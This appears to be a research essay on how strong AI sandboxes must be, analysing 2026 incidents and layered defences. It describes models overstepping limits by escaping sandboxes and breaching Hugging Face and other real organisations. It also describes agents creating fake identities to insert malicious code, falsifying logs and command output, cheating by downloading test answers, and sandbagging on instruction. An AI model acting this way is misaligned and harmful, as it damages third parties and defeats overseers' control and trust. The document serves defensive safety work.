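On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI tightened its controls about three and a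 half weeks before it was sure, which is a sensible way to treat an uncertain estimate.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, so the two models give some idea of the difference between the levels.

| Test, and who ran it | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws in sandbox components | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Understand a program without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
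| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Break into real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out multi-stage attacks | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% on average | 52% on average |
| Zero Energy (UK AISI) | Take over a defended network | Never | Every completed run |

The Critical threshold doesn't correspond to any one of RAND's levels, because its first condition is only about skill, while RAND's levels also specify people, time, money and access.

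The price of software flaws allows a rough comparison between the model's skill and that of human attackers. In RAND's example, a Chrome flaw costs $500,000, so an OC3 criminal group could buy two with its whole $1 million budget, while an OC4 state operation with $10 million could buy 20. A model that can produce exploits for many hardened systems is therefore closer to OC4 than to OC3 in this one respect. The comparison may overstate the model's skill, because flaws should become cheaper as AI finds more of them.

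A model is harder to compare with OC5, because RAND defines that level partly by expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and nobody outside the agencies can check a model against their secret techniques. A model that meets the Critical threshold could be well short of OC5 or, in some narrow area, already past it.

The threshold may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

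### Why a score is not a ceiling

A designer wants to know the most a model could do, but a test shows only what it did with a particular budget and setup. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million budgeted in the original SandboxEscapeBench study. Someone who had stopped the runs at that earlier budget would probably have concluded that the network was safe.

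Small numbers of attempts are also misleading, because a model that fails every one can still be likely to escape during training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Five attempts will produce no escape about 95% of the time. But a developer that runs the model a thousand times, as it might in an ordinary week of training, should expect around ten escapes.

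In most tests, the model works under simpler conditions than in real use. SandboxEscapeBench used a single basic agent with no web search or long-term memory. UK AISI thinks better software around the agent, a bigger budget or a human guide could each improve the Zero Energy results. Real training can involve many agents, and they may find ways to share what they learn, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

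Tests also become less useful as models improve. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months, and SandboxEscapeBench stayed useful for two months. OpenAI has stopped using two older hacking tests for the same reason. Once a model solves every task, the test shows only a minimum for its skill, and a far better model will get the same score.

A model may also perform below its ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But in 92% of its failures GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and it often asked for proof that the hacking was authorised, so its lower score doesn't show that it is the weaker hacker. The risk of underestimating a model in this way is one reason to switch off its safeguards when measuring its skill, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy.

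Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is a more serious problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without being noticed, Astra succeeded, even though OpenAI's monitors could read its written reasoning. A low score from a model this capable is therefore reliable only if the model did as well as it could, and the developer may have no good way to check. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

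### Why a high score is not a state's skill

Most of these tests had nobody defending the target. SandboxEscapeBench had no monitoring, so the agent did not need to avoid detection. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Its computers lacked the security updates released since September, and one of Windows' stronger protections for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A company's security staff might have noticed an intruder experimenting on their systems for 15 hours.

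Avoiding detection is the one skill in the table that hardly improved from Sol to Astra. This matters because spies usually want to remain in a network for months. Mythos Preview tends to crash its sandbox, which would make it hard to begin a secret operation unnoticed. But an agent in a sandbox may need to stay hidden for only a few minutes if it already has a working exploit and could do the damage with a single message to the outside.

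A state campaign also involves much more than exploiting one flaw. The attackers have to choose targets, keep access after defenders install updates, coordinate people and equipment, and use what they steal. Tests with a fixed goal, such as obtaining one administrator's password data, leave out most of this.

Another reason for caution is that in September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of software updates but no comparable rise in real attacks. This is fairly weak evidence about the models' skill, however, because the public versions have safeguards that the tests remove, and the most careful attacks might not have been discovered.

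A skilled model may also be unlikely to attack. OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks in a simulated setting and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But when outside testers examined Astra, it tried to insert harmful code into simulated open-source projects and created fake identities, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Good behaviour makes an attack less likely, but a barrier needs the same strength to stop one.

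### State-level skill in late 2026

By December 2026, models had shown that they could find zero-days in serious products, turn some of them into working exploits and take over a defended network that nobody was watching. These abilities used to belong mainly to well-funded teams. OpenAI's browser result would have been respectable work for a state agency a few years ago. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that AI's progress changes the risks for every organisation.

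These tests have not shown that models can reliably defeat fully hardened targets or stay hidden from an alert security team, or that they can run a campaign for months. Astra's fake identities are a small step towards the deception that states practise, but creating an identity is much easier than using it to recruit someone.

These gaps help a sandbox's designer less than they would help a foreign ministry. The model starts inside the sandbox with software to attack, and the designer's main worry is flaws in that software, which is the area where models are strongest. It now seems prudent to assume that a frontier model can find a zero-day in a runtime, file parser or operating-system kernel. The public evidence on hypervisors is much thinner. No model has publicly broken one, but a designer who relies on that is relying on a gap in the testing. The models in these tests were also several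 weeks or months old when the results came out.

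## What the failures of 2026 show about the skill an escape takes

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI each disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems, or tried to, during tests of the models' hacking skill. Developers and testers were relying on these sandboxes, unlike those in a benchmark, and were exposed to any mistakes in them. How strong a sandbox should have been depends on how much skill the model needed to escape, which was sometimes much less than the skill it showed afterwards.

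### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, its test of whether models can exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release caused most of the trouble. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the package store, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" in its first statement on the incident.

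According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and such notes gradually became a message board. The agents needed no software flaw for this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that could write to the store. On 26 May agents did exploit a flaw, to make the store contact internet sites for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not yet understand its significance.

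On 26 June agents found a previously unknown flaw in how the store renewed logins and used it to become administrators. The next day a monitoring tool warned that something was scanning the research network. Staff on call traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that the test did not need to stop, and it continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

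A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, having found another unknown flaw in the same product. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine surrounding their containers. One tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection, so it went through the package store instead.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. They found login details that its users had exposed online and combined them with zero-days in how the company processed uploaded data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and gained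 administrator-level access to parts of its production systems. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis, reports that the attack took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery only on 19 July, 11 days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July.

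#### The skill it took

OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in the package store that agents exploited between 26 June and 13 July. At the average price paid at Pwn2Own Berlin, about $27,600, four zero-days would cost about $110,400. That is 11 times the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional (OC2), but only about a ninth of the budget it assumes for a crime syndicate (OC3). The comparison is rough, because the contest's average comes from other products and a syndicate would need time as well as money. Still, it suggests that a builder planning only for well-funded criminals should already have considered what would happen if the package store were compromised.

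Planning for a state-level attacker would have required a stronger design. One agent got past two layers of protection by defeating its container and then getting around the network controls. RAND requires four independent layers at SL4 but only two at SL3, so a sandbox with only the SL3 minimum could have lost both layers to this agent.

A package store with no route to the internet, or a separate barrier on the far side of the store, would probably have stopped the July attack. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It had "tested and validated" the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those tests evidently did not cover an attacker who could chain together unknown flaws in the store. Designing the sandbox against a stronger attacker would have given OpenAI a reason to include that case.

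A stronger design would not have made up for how OpenAI responded to warnings. OpenAI could have stopped the tests in late May, on 27 June or after the outage in July. The decision to restart on 7 July seems the hardest to defend, at least in hindsight. By then OpenAI knew that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take over the store, and blocking that flaw did not make them less able to find another. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

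The agents also knew more about the sandbox than an outside attacker would. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet route were available, so the model had in effect practised on the same package store. During training, OpenAI sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by probing the surrounding systems. A designer should therefore assume the attacker may have learned the sandbox's weak points before the test begins.

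Some of what the agents did took no unusual skill. On 19 July, some of them noticed that an OpenAI machine had a publicly known flaw in its Linux kernel. They downloaded an existing exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. Agents in another run found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read, and used it to become administrators again. Installing updates promptly and thoroughly clearing out what earlier agents had left would have closed these two routes, whatever level of attacker the sandbox was designed to stop.

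### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for models that had reached the internet when they should not have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. In each incident, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra.

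The models had been asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither company knew.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
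- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's stolen login details to go further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

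Getting out of these environments took no skill. Once outside, the models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords and reading login details from a page that should not have been public. Mythos 5's attack was more elaborate, but its persistence stands out more. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, tried and failed to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

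In a later assessment, Anthropic added an incident that the first search had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation, that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. So a sandbox's owner can't count on a model to notice that it has left the test and stop.

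Other companies' models had used the same environments. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, apparently through a basic flaw. A day later, Meta disclosed a similar attack by its model Muse Spark 1.1. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive that the disclosure raised fundamental questions about the company's sandboxing. But Irregular told Reuters that the case involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated hacking, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

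Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the real site lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. Irregular has an interest in playing the incident down, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts agree that it took little skill. Irregular treats the companies' later disclosures as part of the same issue that Anthropic first made public.

Designing against a different attacker would not have changed the basic plan, which was already to have no internet connection. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Designing against a state-level attacker might have helped indirectly by requiring a second barrier. But if Irregular had set up both barriers under the same misunderstanding, both could have been open. A barrier that Anthropic controlled and checked itself would have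 been more likely to hold.

Finding such a mistake afterwards is hard. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Irregular adds that the attacks usually came after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security monitors flag almost everything in a hacking test as suspicious. Testing the connection before the run would have been much easier than searching the logs afterwards.

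### An allowed website and deliberate internet access

On 7 August the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had cheated on a hacking test designed by UK AISI. According to the Chinese newspaper report *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (每日经济新闻, 2026), most websites were blocked, but GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was allowed for maintaining software packages. Kimi K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the public copy of the test with ordinary commands and read the answers. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes this as breaking out of the test environment, but in the terms used here it was a misconfiguration.

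The model did not attack anyone. UK AISI replied that the tester had set up the environment wrongly. The newspaper notes that Chinese models are clearly weaker at hacking than the leading American ones, which is consistent with the escape having taken little skill. A sandbox design that allowed access to GitHub for convenience would not have stopped an amateur.

UK AISI had a more serious incident. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

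In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the change. UK AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

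No barrier failed, so this case doesn't show how much skill an escape takes. The agent's behavior outside is still relevant to which attacker a sandbox should be designed against. Once it had internet access, the agent started trying to manipulate people, so the access gave it another method of attack as well as more computers to target.

UK AISI admits that it had judged this kind of access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its policy of matching the sandbox to the model's ability and the stakes was reasonable, but it relied on an outdated estimate. Always assuming a state-level attacker would probably have ruled out unrestricted access, or at least made someone justify it. Restricting access would have made the test less realistic. UK AISI now plans to restrict connections more finely and to monitor tests as they run.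 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

### The argument from misconfiguration

The table compares the incidents by what went wrong.

| Incident | Weakness | Skill needed to get out | Would a nation-state-level design have prevented it? |
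|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in a permitted package store | High: finding and exploiting zero-days | Probably, if staff had also acted on the warnings |
| Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | Internet connection left open by mistake | None | Only if it included a check of the connection or a separately controlled barrier |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Site with the answers on the list of permitted destinations | Very little: ordinary commands | Probably, if the tester had set it up correctly |
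| Agents at UK AISI | Internet access granted on purpose | None | Probably, by ruling out unrestricted access, at some cost in realism |

The table covers six disclosures but only four separate causes, because the Irregular row contains three companies' disclosures. In three of the four, the model did not have to defeat any barrier. This supports the view that developers should worry less about how strong an attacker to design against and more about whether their existing barriers work.

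Routine checks also take little time. Someone inside Irregular's environment could have tried to contact an outside address before the test and found the open connection within minutes. Frontier Security drew a similar lesson from Kimi K3. It advises testers to block all network access by default and to check the restrictions from inside, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайська модель обійшла захист тестового середовища* (InternetUA, 2026). Testers can take both measures without first deciding whether to design against a nation-state-level attacker.

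A very ambitious design could make a sandbox less secure. Staff can misconfigure each extra control, and OpenAI notes that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A small testing company that tried to copy a data centre built to withstand a state attacker might end up with a dozen controls that nobody had time to check. A simpler sandbox that staff tested every morning could well be safer against the incidents in the lower three rows.

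This is a good argument for doing the checks first, but a much weaker one about how strong the finished sandbox should be, because a count of incidents covers only the routes that models actually took. A model with an open connection doesn't need to look for a zero-day. Mythos 5 used basic techniques in Irregular's environment, but the earlier Mythos Preview had solved every escape task in SandboxEscapeBench. We can't infer from the Irregular case that a closed connection would have held Mythos 5, because nothing tested whether it would.

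### The argument from unknown flaws

OpenAI's repairs in early July came close to testing what agents do when the easy routes are closed. Staff removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw they had found and limited the requests agents could make. Some early attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt store failed. But agents found another way within two days of the rebuild, so closing the known holes delayed them only briefly. On 9 July, one of them kept trying after the network rules had blocked it.

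Three features of the case limit how far it generalizes. The research model was unusually persistent, about 1,200 agents were sharing discoveries through the message board, and the package store was a large commercial product with many features the sandbox didn't need. A simpler store might have taken longer to exploit, and a weaker or less persistent model working alone might never have got past the repaired one.

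Even so, a builder who assumes an ordinary attacker has no reason to prepare for the failure of a service that is up to date and correctly configured. The package store's maker did not know about the flaws that the agents used, so OpenAI could not have found them by checking that all updates were installed. It had to assume that the store might fail and have another way to stop the agents. Routine checks find where a sandbox departs from its plan, but they don't help when the plan relies on a service that a skilled attacker can break.

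It is less clear whether that attacker has to be a state. A criminal group at OC3 could afford a zero-day in a package store, so planning for such a group might have been enough to make a builder add another barrier behind the store. The case for a state-level attacker depends on the rest of the incident. Within about three weeks, agents found several unknown flaws in one product, defeated a container, used more zero-days against another company and started again after repairs. A builder planning for OC3 might reasonably have expected one of these, but probably not all of them together.

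An escape that takes no skill can still do serious damage, because the model keeps all its hacking ability once it is outside. The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of these failures, and OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". But the open connection at Irregular let models into several real organisations, and Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. This risk makes the simple checks more valuable, but the strong barriers are still just as necessary.

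Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own today, but that this may change as models improve. A developer with limited staff should probably fix connections and permissions right away while it rebuilds services whose failure would let an agent escape. If it puts off planning for unknown flaws until no misconfigurations remain, it may wait indefinitely, because people will keep making mistakes.

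### Incidents missing from the public record

All these tallies rest on a small and biased sample. Anthropic looked for its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and developers that haven't looked for incidents have none to report. One more case would change the proportions noticeably. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Including that case brings the separate causes to three open connections and two escapes.

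The sample probably leans towards noisy and clumsy behaviour. OpenAI's agents overloaded the package store, and UK AISI's agent set off an alarm by using Tor. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that a model had broken in. If victims can miss an attack that uses basic techniques, they could certainly miss a careful one, so escapes that took great skill may be under-represented. The sample is also biased the other way, because a spectacular escape attracts more attention than a wrong permission setting that a technician quietly corrects.

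Companies also have an interest in how their failures are described. A developer may prefer to blame an unknown flaw because that sounds unavoidable, while a testing company may prefer to call its error basic because that sounds easy to fix. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, but their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the effectiveness of the safeguards. The main public explanation of why the safeguards failed is therefore OpenAI's own.

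Records made by the agents' environment can mislead as well. METR and Redwood Research found that in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, agents had deliberately falsified the displayed result of a command. Those cases were easy to spot, and the agents seemed to be testing the method. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence that few serious incidents remain hidden, at least at that company. But Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. A new set of monitors that Anthropic tried on the known incidents missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

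## Choosing independent layers of protection

In July, OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machine around their containers and then got past the network rules through the package store. OpenAI has since designed a new research environment, assuming something like this will happen again. The design is meant to keep the rest of the environment secure if an attacker takes over any single test run, service or computer, possibly through a zero-day. OpenAI also expects models may attack the controls, for example by changing the network rules.

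Anthropic reached a similar view after its own incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong at Irregular, nothing else kept the models off the internet. Anthropic had no routine check that a sandbox was sealed, and no monitoring in those tests that could intervene during a run.

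### The container or virtual machine

The innermost layer keeps the agent's commands away from the host. A correctly configured, up-to-date container stops an agent that knows only published attacks, but an agent that exploits a new flaw in the kernel or in the program that runs the containers can escape. Rashidi gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use, which let a specially made container reach the host's files. Every sandbox that relied on runc was vulnerable until its owner installed the fix.

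On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every run in its container service to use a micro virtual machine, a stripped-down virtual machine with less software that could contain flaws. The August plan requires virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code. OpenAI also applies its isolation rules to programs that only process a model's output, because a malicious file can exploit flaws in the program that opens it. Some agents had already tried to put malicious code into the container that graded them.

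The main hacking benchmarks leave out hypervisors, but models have broken them in other tests. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits describes asking GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. It escaped three times, first by using recently published flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg installed every available update, the model switched to flaws that were public but had not yet reached the people who package Linux updates, or that nobody had labelled as security problems. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual-machine software from its newest source code, and the model found several zero-days.

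This was one engineer's trial on one computer, so it gives no success rate, and a hardened commercial system should be harder to break. The model also crashed the host so badly that Dinaburg had to restart it by hand, which an operator would probably notice. But stronger versions of this layer also have weaknesses. According to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), Firecracker, a minimal virtual-machine program, provided only some containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own testing agents had found escapes from hardened virtual machines.

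A well-configured container is probably enough against an amateur. A developer defending against a professional with published exploits needs a virtual machine and very prompt updates. If the sandbox is designed against an attacker who can find zero-days, the developer needs the smallest virtual machine that can run the experiment and a plan for when it fails. The host should hold no useful passwords or other experiments, and staff should wipe it after each run.

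Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation. It searched its recent internal tests and found no run in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. It found misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Network rules at the sandbox

OpenAI now protects high-risk runs with two separate sets of network rules, one at the sandbox and the other across the *cluster*, the larger group of machines the sandbox belongs to.

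Network rules at the sandbox can fit the task closely. If a run needs one internal server, the rules can permit that server and block every other address, including other agents' sandboxes. But if the host enforces these rules, an agent that takes over the host can switch them off.

The rules are safer written as a list of permitted destinations than as a list of forbidden ones, because any destination the author forgets stays blocked. A list of forbidden destinations requires its author to think of every harmful one. Rashidi describes a similar problem with lists of forbidden commands. A tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 such lists published on GitHub and found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

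The rules also have to hold when something else breaks. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal model whose proxy, the program meant to carry its network traffic, had failed. The model wrote its own low-level network code and probed Amazon's cloud services for a way to the internet. A weaker model might have reported the fault. The designer of a sandbox for a more capable model has to consider every kind of traffic the machine can send, including kinds that no ordinary program on it uses.

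### Network rules at the cluster

The cluster's rules run on gateways and firewalls outside the sandbox's host, so they should still hold after an agent takes over that host, as OpenAI's did at first on 9 July.

An agent can defeat the outer rules by changing them. On 19 July, agents gained enough control of OpenAI's cloud account to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of the container service to the internet. The new design includes controls to prevent a run, or a service an agent has taken over, from changing its own boundary or opening a new path.

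An agent can also send data out through a service that the rules allow. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes a case from 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. An agent working on an information-search task was supposed to have no internet access, but it sent queries to a public chatbot through a *DNS resolver*, which translates website names into numeric addresses. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls and stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in three months.

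From Kahn's account, this looks more like a misconfiguration than an escape, since the agent used a service that OpenAI had left within its reach. Most networked software looks up domain names, so an engineer can easily permit lookups without realizing they can carry messages. A second firewall that also permits lookups adds no protection against this route.

Against a weak attacker, one carefully written list of permitted destinations may be enough. Against an attacker who can find zero-days, the inner and outer rules should run on different products, and no account should be able to change both. The developer can also remove the connection altogether. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access.

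### Supporting services

A package store or web cache gives the developer one place to inspect requests for outside material. But many runs share the service, so an agent that takes it over may be able to reach the other runs as well as the internet.

OpenAI's package store also supplied container images. On 9 July an agent used a zero-day in the store to replace a trusted image with one of its own. Any test that later fetched that image would have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did, but the virtual machine around each run would not have stopped the agent's image from being fetched.

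Even a service that works correctly can help an agent get out of its sandbox. In May, agents with permission to read web pages through the web cache found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed. One agent used them to set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed the agent's traffic to other sites, so a rule that permitted Hugging Face in effect permitted many more destinations.

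The package store had also linked agents that were supposed to work separately. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. Separate virtual machines could not prevent this while all the agents had permission to write to the same store.

OpenAI first blocked its container service's access to the store and then removed the store from the service. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain. High-risk runs may use only cached internet access, and only where the work needs it. Other research can fetch live pages case by case. Anthropic has retired some shared internal services and requires the others to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

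An updated service with narrow permissions is a reasonable barrier against an ordinary attacker. A stronger attacker may take over even an updated service, so the developer should keep what the service holds and can reach to a minimum. One option is to give each run a read-only copy of the packages it needs and destroy the copy afterwards. An agent that broke into the copy would find no messages from other agents, no administrator password and no internet connection.

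### Credentials

Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that prove who is making a request. Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do after it has broken through another layer of protection. If a token only allows one run to read one folder, an agent that steals it gains very little.

OpenAI's shared login for the package store did the opposite, and agents turned it into an administrator's login. In a later break-in, on 19 July, agents went further and obtained tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's passwords, for its cloud identity system and for the platform that builds and updates the container service. An agent with this kind of access may not need to break the next barrier, because it can log in as someone allowed to change it.

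Cancelling stolen tokens does not stop agents that hold the store's signing key, as some did that day, because they can make new tokens. The developer has to replace the key and everything that depends on it. When responding on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

OpenAI has since reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that remain active when nobody is using them. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also tells outside testers to keep model access keys outside the sandbox, so the sandbox holds no key for the agent to steal.

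Rashidi's survey includes a system called PORTICO that issues a permission for one part of a task and cancels it when that part ends. Short-lived permissions make a stolen token less useful to an attacker who needs days. They help less against a fast agent, which may use the token within seconds, or an agent that controls the system issuing the permissions. A developer facing an attacker that strong needs separate issuing systems for the sandbox, the network and the monitors, with no administrator account that works on all of them.

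### Monitoring and shutdown

Monitoring limits how long an agent can continue after it has broken a barrier. OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines and decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. It also runs small detectors on a model's internal activity at every token the model produces. If these detect something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions.

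OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. After someone decides to stop a run, a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI built this system to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models if it goes down itself, so an agent gains no extra time by crashing it.

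The human steps take far longer than the shutdown. Suppose again that 1,200 agents each run one command a minute. They would run 700 commands in the 35 seconds the shutdown takes, but 72,000 in the hour that OpenAI's rules allow for the alert and the decision. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days, but would be much too slow to stop an agent that needed to send only one harmful message.

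During Anthropic's internal hacking tests, a classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape the sandbox, or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If the classifier flags an action, it stops the command from running, so no harmful message gets out. It also ends the task and alerts a person. An agent can still get past the classifier by making an attack look like ordinary work, which is easier in a hacking test because much of the ordinary work also involves attacks.

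Blocking is harder to use safely in training because the model may learn to evade the classifier to earn rewards. Anthropic uses a modified version in training to reduce this incentive. Anthropic's monitoring also depended on staff choosing the right settings, so the company is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

A monitor needs evidence that the agent can't alter. Agents in the July incident tried to erase or falsify their records, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Against a weak attacker, an alarm that staff check promptly may be enough. Against a stronger one, the developer should keep the logs on a separate system and have the run stop automatically if nobody responds to the alarm. OpenAI is working on such a stop.

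### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and each has a one in ten chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

Suppose there is also a 2% chance that an agent finds one flaw that defeats all three layers. In the other 98% of cases, the layers fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. This is 21 times the original figure, and the shared flaw accounts for about 95% of the new total.

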